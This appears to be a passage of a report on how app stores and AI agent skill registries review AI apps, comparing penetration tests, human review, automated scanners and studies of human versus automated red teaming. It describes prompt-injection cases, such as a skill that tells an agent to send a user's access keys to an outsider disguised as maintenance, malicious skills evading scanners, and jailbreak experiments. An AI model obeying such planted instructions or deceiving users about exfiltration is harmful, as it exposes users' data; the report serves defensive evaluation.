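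Microsoft pays for up to 12 days of manual testing if the developer doesn't already commission annual tests. To limit wasted effort, it won't schedule the test until analysts have approved half of the applicable controls. Twelve eight-hour days are 96 hours, eight times as long as the hypothetical red team test of the notes assistant. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises anything comparable for its directory.

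### What a penetration test finds and misses

An app automatically fails certification if its penetration test finds serious flaws such as guessable administrator accounts, exposed source code or a way to insert commands into a database. If the notes assistant's developer applied, the tester might discover that changing a number in a web address opens another customer's notes, a flaw that could expose every user.

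The same test could easily miss the notes assistant's worst failure, emailing a salary to a stranger, because the conventional software worked correctly. The user had logged in, the app had permission to read the notes, and the email tool sent the message specified in the model's output.

Microsoft's list of automatic failures doesn't mention prompt injection, even though a post on Microsoft's community site calls it the number one attack on AI agents. Some prompt injection flaws would fall under a broader criterion, which covers any easily exploited flaw that could expose a large amount of personal data. But the required scope refers to standard lists of software weaknesses, and a testing company could probably meet that requirement without sending the model one hostile prompt.

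Certification includes a separate review of AI, in which an analyst reads the developer's answers about responsible AI alongside the manifest to understand how the app works with Copilot and what it does for the customer. The analyst approves this part if the information fits the app's expected function and meets published standards from Microsoft or NIST, the US standards agency. The review is manual, but the analyst examines documents, whereas Microsoft's own red team attacks running products.

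### Salesforce's security review

Salesforce makes software for managing customer relationships. Its store, AgentExchange, sells add-ons and AI agents for that software, and most kinds must pass a security review before Salesforce lists them.

Developers do the first round of testing. Salesforce's *Required Materials for Security Review Submission* requires reports from automated scans of the source code and, if the app uses outside web services, from scans of those services while they run. Developers must explain any findings they consider false positives. They also supply logins for a working copy of the app and for every outside system it uses.

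People on Salesforce's Product Security team then test the app. Salesforce's *Submit Your Solution for Security Review* describes them as "masquerading as attackers who have access to a running instance". They follow the customer's data, so if the notes assistant copied notes to its developer's server, they would test how securely it did so. The tester in the invented example had no permission to run such a test, but Salesforce can require developers to grant access before it lists their apps.

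This is the closest any store so far has come to promising manual red teaming of every app of a given kind. However, the reviewers look for security vulnerabilities, and Salesforce doesn't say whether they also try to manipulate an agent's model. Salesforce's *How the AgentExchange Security Review Works* calls the review "black-box" and "time-limited", and warns that it may not detect every type of problem at first.

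| Stage | Typical time | Fee for a paid app |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the submission is complete | 1–2 weeks | $999, paid on submission |
| First security test | 3–4 weeks | Included |
| Retest after code fixes | 2–3 weeks | Another $999 |

*Times and fees from Salesforce's documentation. Free apps pay no fee.*

Salesforce reports that most submissions pass on the second attempt, so a typical seller of a paid app would pay $1,998 and wait six to nine weeks, plus repair time. The second fee gives developers a reason to test properly before they submit, and Salesforce warns that poorly tested submissions rarely pass. According to Salesforce's *AgentExchange Security Review Stages*, a developer who only needs to explain false positives doesn't pay again. This is fair to developers whose code was sound, but it also makes disputing a finding cheaper than fixing it.

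Salesforce doesn't disclose how many hours its testers spend or whether the $999 fee covers their cost. At $100 an hour, roughly what OpenAI paid its GPT-4 red teamers, the fee would buy about ten hours of testing, slightly less than the twelve spent on the notes assistant.

### Salesforce's rules for AI agents

Agents on AgentExchange must also follow design rules that limit what a manipulated model can do. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* requires an agent to ask for confirmation before it changes a customer's data or sends email on a user's behalf. This requirement is close to the stronger fix proposed for the notes assistant, but it works only if the user reads the request before approving it.

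Another rule doesn't depend on the user's attention. For example, a shopping agent that looks up orders for the public must first verify who the customer is. The software then limits the search to that customer's orders, using an identity that no one can type into the chat. Even if someone persuaded the model to ask for a stranger's order, the search would not return it.

A reviewer can check rules like these by reading the agent's settings and code, which is quicker than trying hundreds of prompts. Developers must also treat the model's output as untrusted, for example by checking that a record number has the right format before using it. Salesforce bans connections to outside language models, such as those from OpenAI and Google, in favour of its own service. The ban limits developers' choices but lets Salesforce test and repair the models behind many agents centrally.

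The rules on prompts are vaguer. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Prompts* requires developers to guard against prompt injection whenever untrusted text enters a prompt, but calls the defences "an evolving area" and sets no test for them. A developer could meet the rule with a weak defence, and whether reviewers noticed would depend on which attacks they tried.

### Who can afford these reviews

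Fees and audits allow a store to spend more on each app partly because they reduce the number of apps. Few of the people who made OpenAI's three million custom GPTs would have paid $999 to list one. The amount is small for a company with paying customers. An app with 100 users paying $10 a month would bring in $2,000 in two months, enough to cover two attempts.

The preparation is probably a bigger barrier than the money. One of Microsoft's certification controls requires a second person to review every code change, which a developer working alone can't arrange. That developer might still pass, because Microsoft scores each area of security and doesn't require every control. Salesforce also takes a company's size into account when it reads the documents. Both companies have tried not to exclude small sellers, but a firm that already has security staff and policies will find the process much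 easier.

Microsoft's certification is optional, so a small developer can sell through its store without it, but businesses that filter their search for certified apps won't see the developer's app. On AgentExchange, Salesforce pays for free apps to get the same kind of review as paid ones. This makes sense, since a free app can leak as much data as a paid one.

### How long a review stays valid

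Microsoft 365 Certification lasts a year. The penetration test report can be up to 12 months old when the developer submits it, so the last report the analysts read could be about two years old when the certificate expires. Developers are supposed to commission a new test every year and notify Microsoft of significant changes in the meantime.

Salesforce usually repeats its review yearly and can demand another at any time. Between reviews, developers can release new versions after completing a short declaration. According to Salesforce's *Periodic Security Re-Reviews on AgentExchange*, AgentExchange listings show which version Salesforce last reviewed and when, and developers can request a new review to update the date. Customers can see how old the review is, which Anthropic's "Verified" checkmark alone doesn't show.

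An incident in Microsoft's store shows what can go wrong when an approved add-in is not reviewed again. AgreeTo was an Outlook add-in for scheduling meetings. It had no AI agent, but like a connector, it loaded its content from an outside server. Microsoft approved its manifest in December 2022. The developer later abandoned the product, and an attacker took over its web address and used it to show a fake Microsoft sign-in page inside Outlook. Koi, a security company that sells monitoring of such software, found records of more than 4,000 victims. The attacker also ran at least a dozen other phishing operations, so it is unclear how many of the victims had used AgreeTo.

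Microsoft had removed the add-in by 12 February 2026 and told The Hacker News (2026) that it would improve its detection of malicious behaviour. Google had removed AgreeTo's broken browser extension a year earlier, and even a simple yearly functional test would have shown Microsoft that the scheduler no longer worked.

Microsoft's policy for agents now requires calls to an MCP server to stay within a domain the developer has verified. AgreeTo's content came from an address on a shared hosting service, so a similar rule might have blocked it. But the developer's own domain had expired too, so Microsoft would have to keep checking who owns a domain after approval.

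Attackers can also misuse an approved app without changing it. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts in August 2025. They used stolen access tokens, the digital keys that connected Drift, a third-party app, to its customers' accounts. Salesforce helped revoke the tokens and removed Drift from its store. It later removed apps from another company, Gainsight, after a related incident, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident*.

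It isn't clear what review Drift had passed, so the theft doesn't show that Salesforce's testers missed a flaw. Red teaming an app's conversations would do little to prevent such thefts. Parts of Microsoft's certification are more relevant, such as its checks on who can reach customers' data and encryption keys.

No outside researchers appear to have tested either company's review by submitting agents built to break the rules, as Cheng and colleagues did with voice apps. The reviews' detection rates are therefore unknown. Salesforce's *Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions* (2023) makes no guarantee about the security of any app, reviewed or not, and leaves customers to evaluate each app's security themselves.

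## Apple and Google: human review of AI apps on phones

Apple's App Store and Google Play, the main stores for iPhone and Android apps, use human reviewers even though they receive millions of submissions a year. At that volume, they can't charge $999 and spend a month on each submission, as Salesforce does. Apple's process is better documented, because the company publishes yearly figures and a 2021 trial revealed how many reviewers it employed. Most phone apps are ordinary software, but many now generate text, images or video with AI, and these go through the same review.

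### What Apple rejects

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The total is much larger than the number of apps in the store, about 2.2 million, because developers submit updates and can submit an app several times. Apple later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected.

Apple cited its performance rules in 1,354,418 rejections and its safety rules in only 151,159. Documents from the 2021 trial, reported in AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station on display*, show that Apple needed more information in 14% of rejections. In about 10%, the app had bugs that a functional test would find.

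Apple itself emphasises more serious problems. *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month* records that in 2025 Apple rejected over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations, over 371,000 for copying other apps, spamming or misleading users, and over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. Trystan Kosmynka, who ran app review, testified in 2021 that without it the iPhone would be a "free for all" and "incredibly dangerous to customers, to kids".

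These totals don't show how much Apple missed, and the judge in the 2021 case noted that rejection rates reveal nothing about errors.

### Minutes per app

The case began when Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple over its control of iPhone apps. At the time, Apple had 500 human reviewers for about 100,000 submissions a week, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021). That is about 200 submissions per reviewer, which allows 12 minutes for each in a 40-hour week, while the test of the invented notes assistant took sixty times as long.

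In 2009 Apple had 40 reviewers for 8,500 submissions a week, and at least two of them studied each app, according to Fortune's *40 staffers. 2 reviews. 8,500 iPhone apps per week* (2009). 9to5Mac (2019), citing a CNBC investigation, put the team at 300 people, each with a quota of 50 to 100 apps a day. Software called Watchtower tracked how many apps each person reviewed per hour.

| Year | Reviewers | Submissions a week | Reviewer minutes per submission |
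|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 40 | 8,500 | 11, split between two people |
| 2019 | 300 | 75,000–150,000, from the daily quota | 5–10 |
| 2021 | 500 | 100,000 | 12 |
| 2025 | Not disclosed; 500 assumed | 175,000 | 7 |

*Minutes calculated for a 40-hour week spent entirely on reviews.*

Review times vary a lot around the average. About 60% of reviews in the trial documents were of updates, which may need less attention. If each update took five minutes to review, reviewers in 2021 would have had about 22 minutes for each new app. Software also does part of the review before a person sees the app. MacRumors describes a tool called Mercury that looks for hidden code, checks the listing and runs the app to see which files and hardware it uses.

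According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2021), human reviewers confirm that an app matches its description and that the access it requests suits its purpose, so a tic-tac-toe game that asks for health data may fail. The court found these tasks straightforward but thought they needed a person. Reviewers also judge context, since nudity may be acceptable in a medical app but not elsewhere. Kosmynka testified that his team had found hidden features and new kinds of threats that the automated tools missed. Searching for hidden features comes close to red teaming, but most of the work the court described is functional testing with a policy check.

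In its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2021), which it asked the court to adopt, Epic Games called Apple's app review "cursory". The court agreed that the process was imperfect but found that it made iPhones more secure, mainly by stopping apps that trick users. Apple's former head of app review had put the error rate at around 15% in 2015, which the court considered relatively small. That figure may combine wrong approvals with wrong rejections, and it is too old to apply to today's review. But at 2025 volumes, even a 5% error rate would mean about 455,000 wrong decisions a year.

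### More apps, written faster

AI coding tools now let people with little or no programming experience build apps, a practice known as vibe coding. Weekly App Store submissions rose from 130,000 in 2024 to 175,000 in 2025. The App Store added about 560,000 apps in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to TweakTown (2026). An analyst at the research firm Sensor Tower linked the rise to AI coding tools, but AppleInsider's *Vibe coding significantly boosted App Store review submissions in 2025* notes that the figures don't directly show how developers wrote the apps.

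Apple says its review has "seamlessly scaled" to handle the volume, but it doesn't disclose whether it hired more reviewers. Maintaining the 2021 average review time of 12 minutes would have required 875 people in 2025. Apple may have hired enough people or automated more of the work.

In early 2026, approval times for some developers grew from 24 hours to as many as 30 days, according to The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back*. One poster in the Apple Developer Forums thread *Unusually long "waiting for review" time* waited 15 days, then received feedback six minutes after the review began.

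Such long waits were probably exceptions. The software vendor Choicely reports in *How Long Does App Review Take?* (2026) that tracked submissions across 2026 averaged 6 to 15 hours in the queue and another one to two hours in review. Human reviewers can't be working on a submission for all of that review time. At one hour per submission, Apple would have needed almost 4,400 reviewers even at 2025's volume.

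### Google's AI-assisted reviewers

Google publishes less about its human reviewers. In its latest yearly statement, from February 2026, Google reports that it runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and rechecks apps after publication. It also reports adding its newest generative AI models to the review process to help human reviewers find complex malicious patterns faster. The statement doesn't give the number of reviewers or the time they spend on each app.

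It also doesn't give the share of human reviews that use AI. The most recent figure comes from January 2025, when Google announced that AI assisted over 92% of its human reviews for harmful apps. That figure covers only reviews in which a person took part, so it doesn't show how many apps a person looked at. Google doesn't explain how the AI assists reviewers either. It could save them a lot of time by pointing to suspicious code, but if it suggests a verdict, a busy reviewer might repeat its mistakes.

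Google says it kept 1.75 million policy-violating apps off its store in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024. It credits measures such as developer verification and mandatory checks before review with discouraging bad submissions. But the total would also fall if Google had missed more violations, and the published figures don't rule that out.

### Nudify apps in both stores

Nudify apps use AI to turn ordinary photos of people into sexual images. Google's rules ban apps that claim to undress people, and Apple's rules forbid "overtly sexual or pornographic material". For *Broken Promises*, published in January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project investigated whether Apple's and Google's app stores carried such apps anyway.

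The testers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tried dozens of apps from the top results, as well as dozens from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC. All the test pictures were AI-generated images of women who don't exist. With image and video generators, the testers uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked the app to undress her. With face-swap apps, they tried to put a clothed woman's face on a nude body. They used only free features. Some apps had no free features, but their home screens showed ready-made effects for undressing women.

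The Tech Transparency Project identified 64 different apps, with 55 on Google Play, 47 in Apple's store, and 38 in both. The count is broad because it includes apps that put women in bikinis or other minimal clothing. It can't be used to calculate a failure rate because the project doesn't give the exact number of apps it tried. The apps had more than 705 million total downloads, but many users may have wanted only the harmless features.

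Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps by hand and found that 109 (70%) could create nonconsensual nude images, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. Another 16 blocked only some attempts.

Apple and Google asked the Tech Transparency Project for its list. Apple then told CNBC it had removed 28 of the apps and warned the developers of others, although the investigators counted 27 removals. Google told CNBC it had suspended several apps, and hours later it had removed 31. The speed suggests many of the violations were easy to confirm once someone pointed them out.

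Apple could fairly reply that a list of bad apps doesn't show how many more there would be without review. The court rejected some of Epic's examples in 2021 for that reason. But the problem continued after the removals. In April the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reported that the stores' own search and advertising systems were directing users to nudify apps, and that 31 such apps were rated suitable for minors. In May a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked US state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation unrelated to Epic Games.

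### What a reviewer could have found in minutes

Some of these apps should have failed even a short review. One undressed the woman in a test photo after a single tap on a ready-made effect, and others listed sexual effects on their home screens. A reviewer would have seen these effects unless the developers added them after the review. The stores could also have searched their own listings for suspicious words, as the investigators did.

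General image generators and face-swap apps are harder to judge. The same tool can put a friend's face on a film poster or on a nude body, but the app's listing mentions only the harmless use. Such an app would pass a functional test with ordinary pictures, so the reviewer has to request something forbidden to find the problem. Because the tool also has legitimate uses, the reviewer must then decide whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

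Twelve minutes is probably enough for a basic version of this test. The investigators' requests were plain, and one face-swap app returned the forbidden image in seconds. Apple and Google could give reviewers a few synthetic pictures and a short list of forbidden requests to try on any app that edits photos of people. At only seven minutes per submission, the test would take up much of the review, but most apps don't edit photos and wouldn't need it. Reviewers would also need to test paid features, which the companies could require developers to unlock for them.

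A short test would still miss some failures. On an iPhone, one app would not show a woman topless but would show her in a bikini. Another blurred its result and displayed a warning, but the user could tap to see the nude image, so a hurried reviewer might have recorded a refusal. Reviewers would also need to repeat requests to catch apps that refuse only sometimes.

Testing each app matters more here than it did for the custom GPTs that shared OpenAI's model, because app developers can choose their own image models and filters. Apple and Google have to rely on each developer to fix problems, which some can do quickly. The developer of a dress-up app told the investigators that he had released an Android update with stronger filters that same day, though the iPhone version would take longer. The investigators don't report whether the update worked.

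### Whether the apps changed after approval

The investigators tested the apps in January 2026 and had no record of how the apps had behaved during review. Some developers may have added the sexual effects or weakened their filters after approval. Apple requires developers to resubmit every update, but that doesn't cover changes on a developer's own server, as with connectors.

The court accepted in 2021 that Apple had limited ability to stop "Jekyll and Hyde" apps, which change their behaviour after review, though it noted that newer automated tools might partly address the problem. Epic itself had changed Fortnite this way in August 2020, when it used a "hotfix" to let iPhone players pay it directly, against Apple's rules, according to Courthouse News.

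Deception of this kind probably doesn't explain most of the nudify apps. In one sample, 70% of the face-swap apps failed a manual test, and the likelier explanation is that many of their developers never built an effective filter. If so, a reviewer could have found the problem at submission by trying one forbidden picture.

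## Open skill registries and automated scanning

Apple and Google use human reviewers, even if only for minutes per app. At the start of 2026, ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, had no documented process for reviewing skills before listing them. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became very popular early that year. A skill has the same access as the agent, which on many computers includes files, saved passwords and the ability to run commands.

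### Publishing at the start of 2026

According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), dated 2 February, anyone could publish on ClawHub if their account on the code-sharing site GitHub was at least one week old. Signed-in users could report a skill, and the registry automatically hid it once more than three people had reported it. Moderators could then restore the skill, delete it or ban its publisher. OpenClaw invited volunteers to become moderators through its public chat server.

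This system depended on users noticing harm, but that winter attackers published skills that stole data silently. On 1 February Koi, the security company that also investigated AgreeTo, disclosed a campaign known as ClawHavoc. Within days, researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The skills posed as useful tools and installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, so choosing a popular skill was no safer.

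ClawHub kept growing, from 33,399 listings on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). The paper found little public sign that people were checking the listings. In June, 78% had neither a star nor a comment, and a star doesn't show that anyone checked the skill. In the same month, 85% of readable skills contained signs of a sensitive ability, such as running commands or using the network.

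### How many skills are malicious

Estimates range from about one in eight to one in 600, largely because researchers examined different collections and used different definitions.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA, reports that Koi's first audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. The audit took place during the ClawHavoc campaign, when the registry was small. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues for the security company Snyk, examined 3,984 skills and confirmed that 76 were malicious. It also reported a critical security issue in 13.4% of the skills, or about 530, but that figure includes skills whose developers may have meant no harm.

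*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills. The largest count comes from the antivirus company ESET, which flagged more than 3,000 of roughly 900,000 skills as malicious and about 25,000 more as suspicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

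| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early 2026 | 2,857 | 341 (12%) | Company's audit of ClawHub |
| Snyk, early 2026 | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) | Confirmed by hand; copies counted separately |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 (0.2%) | Confirmed from behaviour |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 (0.3%) | Flagged by the company |
| ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) | Registry's automated verdict |

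*The percentages are not directly comparable.*

Koi, Snyk and ESET all sell security products, so they benefit from alarming numbers. Snyk's 76 is more convincing than most because people checked each case. It may be too low, because the team didn't have time to review every skill its software had flagged, according to Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). Other counts can't be turned into rates because they lack a denominator. One example is the count by the security company Acronis, covered in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026).

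Duplicates inflate some counts of malicious skills. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, started with one collection of 703 malicious skills and had 193 left after removing duplicates within and between collections. Experts also evidently disagree about which skills are malicious, even after a careful study. When Yang, Ying and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills from Liu, Chen and colleagues, they agreed that 95 were malicious but judged 34 harmless and the other 28 either risky or unclear in intent.

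Download totals are even harder to interpret. The security company Zenity found that attackers copied skills on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel, and later added instructions to the copies to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million installs, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. That figure doesn't count unique users, and some installs happened while the copies were still harmless.

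### What the scanners examine

ClawHub began scanning every skill in February 2026 through a partnership with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, The Hacker News reported. OpenClaw announced that it would automatically approve skills that VirusTotal's language model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and block downloads of malicious ones. It would also rescan every active skill daily. OpenClaw cautioned that the scans were "not a silver bullet" and that it expected some false positives.

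VirusTotal checks a skill's files with about 70 antivirus engines, which works well against known malware but much less well against malicious instructions in plain English. ClawHub also runs its own scanner, which uses fixed rules to find suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords. These rules are fast and consistent, but they don't show why a skill needs a password.

A language model can read a skill's instructions and compare them with its stated purpose. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a skill file that told an agent to send a user's access keys to an outsider and present this as maintenance. Antivirus engines had not detected the file after nearly two months, but VirusTotal's language model identified the theft. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra both work for Google, which sells access to the tool, and one example doesn't show how often the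 model succeeds.

ClawHub later added ClawScan, which uses a language model to assess the scanners' results and information about the publisher, then gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. It added NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, in June, and by November it was also using one from the Chinese company Tencent.

The scanners often flag different skills. Koc and colleagues found that, of ClawHub's 67,453 skills, at least one of three scanners had flagged 35,600, but all three had flagged only 468. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. Koc and colleagues attribute this to differences in what each scanner examines, since malware is usually in a skill's bundled files, while SkillSpector concentrates on the skill's instructions. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh and found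 only 33 that all five flagged.

People now have a documented role in moderation, mostly after something has raised suspicion. Under ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety*, severe findings can put a skill or its publisher on hold. Moderators can lift the hold if they confirm a false positive, and publishers can appeal a ban. OpenClaw's acceptable-use rules list "staff review" alongside automated checks and user reports. Neither document describes people trying to make a skill misbehave.

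### Malicious skills that passed

Scanning did not keep all malware off ClawHub. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that were still available between February and May 2026. Two installed programs that stole data from Macs, using a pattern already seen in more than 300 ClawHavoc skills. ClawHub had given one of them a "Pass" and the other no verdict. A third hid known malware from the scanners, and the remaining two were financial schemes. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, but OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, which supports the findings.

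*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June the security firm AIR got a harmless test skill past every scanner it tried. *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* (Zahn) reports that a fake copy of a popular skill, which installs the stealer, passed three scans and was still listed on skills.sh in late November.

Yang and colleagues measured how often scanners fail, which these cases don't show, by testing six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Other researchers had built most of these skills for testing.

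| Scanner | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7% | 0% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 52% | 17% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 69–94% | 7–22% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 80–88% | 7–14% |
| skill-vetter, which no registry in the study used | 92–95% | 6–31% |

*Results from Yang and colleagues. Ranges show the effect of using three different language models.*

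Language models help, but how much depends on the model. On the real skills collected by Liu, Chen and colleagues, Tencent's scanner had an F1 score of 0.79 with one model and 0.16 with another. The test was unusually hard because all its harmless skills were ones that earlier researchers had mistaken for malicious.

In about three-quarters of their misses, the scanners that used language models had detected the malicious behaviour but dismissed it or rated it too low to trigger a block. A human reviewer who read the findings, not just the final verdict, might have caught many of these skills without running them.

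Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. ClawHub's language-model scanner flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal 25% and the rule-based scanner 22%. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have flagged about 24%. They were looking for any serious concern, so this figure doesn't measure how many of those skills were malware. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, and it may not represent the registry.

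### False alarms

Blocking too much can also make a scanner useless. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran SkillSpector on the skills used by a small AI firm. It cleared 15, advised caution on 23 and recommended against installing 15, almost all of them official plugins from established vendors. (Churchill puts the number flagged at 39, but the last two groups add up to 38.) One plugin contained a warning to the agent not to obey hidden instructions, with a quoted example. SkillSpector matched the example and reported the warning as a prompt injection.

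Churchill used only the scanner's rules, without its language model, and assumed that official plugins were safe. The sample also included tools for building other plugins, which naturally discuss running code. The larger study by Yang and colleagues suggests a lower error rate, with 17% of harmless skills wrongly flagged in the same rules-only mode. But adding a language model didn't reliably solve the problem, and with one model the rate rose to 22%.

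Access to passwords or other local data was the most common cause of the mistaken findings that Yang and colleagues examined, accounting for 36% of them. Scanners blocked a skill that makes phone calls because it sent an access key to the calling service, even though that service had issued the key. A person who knew how such services work could probably clear this skill in a minute.

ClawHub has too many warnings for people to check them all. Yang and colleagues collected 84,560 SkillSpector reports from the registry, and 45.8% of them, about 38,700, advised against installing the skill. At fifteen minutes per skill, one person working full time would need almost five years to review them.

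### Content that arrives after the scan

A scan covers the files in a skill, but some skills fetch further material each time they run. The publisher can change that material after the scan, much as a connector's developer can change a server, and daily rescans of the skill's own files would not detect the change.

One of Unit 42's financial cases worked partly this way. The skill offered advice on banks and brokers, but before each answer it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. It then recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list, and therefore the advice, at any time after installation.

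ClawHub (2026) stated on an audit page in May that ClawScan "does not execute the skill or run runtime probes". Koc and colleagues think running skills in an isolated environment and recording what the agent does would give the most accurate evidence, though it would be expensive for a whole registry. Even that test would show only what an outside website sent on the day of the test.

A publisher can also change the skill's own files. ESET warns that a developer could make a useful skill malicious for a day and then change it back. Scanning each new version can catch this if the scanner recognises the harmful change, so such changes are easier to manage than content the registry never receives.

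### What a human red team would have caught

Human testers would probably have caught most of the winter's malware before it was listed. The skills Unit 42 examined required users to complete an extra setup step, which led to the malware. A tester who followed the instructions on a disposable computer would have seen an unexplained download. This kind of functional test requires some monitoring but little adversarial skill. Because the attackers reused so much material, registries could also have turned findings from a few tests into rules that blocked hundreds of copies. Registries have to keep such rules working, though, as the familiar malware that passed in May shows.

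The skill that concealed malware was disguised to get past scanning software, and a person who opened its files would probably have noticed something odd. The financial schemes were mostly visible in the instructions. Anyone who asked the advice skill about brokers could have seen the commission links and questioned them. The other scheme pooled users' cryptocurrency so the operator could profit from a token launch, and a tester might have needed some financial knowledge to see why that was unfair.

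Reading alone would not always have been enough. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills and, as its title indicates, concerns text that a reviewer may never see. That is a good reason to run a suspicious skill as well as read it.

No test before listing could have found the credential theft that attackers later added to the copied skills on skills.sh. A reviewer might have rejected the copies for imitating other people's work, but comparing files and names with software takes less work. For skills that fetch outside content, testers could replace that content with hostile text and see whether the agent obeys, as in the test of the notes assistant. The result would show how much power the publisher has, and the registry could then require the package to include the content.

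The main obstacle is volume. Publishers created 26,229 listings in March alone, counting only those still visible in June. Giving each a twelve-hour red team test would have required about 1,900 full-time testers that month, while a fifteen-minute human check would have required about 40. Testing one skill from each new publisher would take less work, and in ClawHavoc it would have meant twelve tests for the 1,184 skills. Attackers could respond by submitting a harmless skill first or by opening more accounts, which took little effort on ClawHub because it did not verify publishers' identities.

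## Experiments comparing human and automated red teaming

ClawHub would have needed about 1,900 full-time testers to red team one month's new skills by hand. Software could handle that volume, but it can replace people only if it finds the flaws they would find. Researchers have been comparing the two methods since at least 2024. People did much better than software in some comparisons, while software won others by even wider margins. Most of the studies tested attacks on models or simulated assistants, so their results apply only indirectly to the apps in a store.

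### 214,271 attempts at puzzles

Crucible is a free website where people practise attacking language models. In a typical puzzle, the player tries to extract a secret that a model is meant to protect. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 players at 30 Crucible puzzles. Players who used automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for players who worked by hand.

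In these percentages, each player's work on each puzzle is one case, which counts as a success if the player eventually solves the puzzle, however many attempts it takes. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

The researchers had to infer from the site's records who had used automation. They split each player's attempts into sessions at gaps of more than five minutes. They labelled sessions with over 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated, and sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual. A statistical classifier and two LLM judges helped sort the less obvious sessions. Mulla and colleagues think the process probably mislabelled some manual sessions as automated.

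A case counted as automated if the player used automation in any session, and 187 of the 347 automated cases also included manual work. The success rate was 63.1% for these mixed cases and 76.9% for the purely automated ones. The study therefore mainly compares people who used scripts with people who didn't.

Players also chose their own method, which makes the gap hard to interpret. Someone who solves a puzzle in two minutes has no reason to write a script, and players who do write scripts are probably more skilled or persistent than average. Casual players probably lower the manual rate, since 41% of all players never solved a puzzle and half made 18 attempts or fewer in total.

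However, the choice of puzzle doesn't seem to explain the gap. Weighting the manual success rate on each puzzle by how often players automated that puzzle gives about 48%, almost the same as the unweighted rate. The advantage could come from automation itself or from the kind of player who uses it, and the data can't separate the two.

A bigger problem for a store is that every puzzle has a known answer. The player knows what to look for, and the site confirms a solution at once, so a script can try hundreds of variations unattended. A reviewer doesn't know whether an app has a flaw or what it would look like. The invented notes assistant leaked a medical detail in an otherwise correct email, and a script that searched only for leaked passwords would have passed it.

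### Experts in long conversations

In 2024, expert testers did far better than the automated attacks then in common use. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red teamers to obtain answers to 240 harmful requests from a small model protected by different defences. Each tester had 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try each request. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and an LLM judge both approved it.

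The team also ran six automated attacks on the same requests and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. Against the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, people succeeded on 52%, 75% and 88% of requests, while the automated attacks succeeded on 8%, 10% and 68%.

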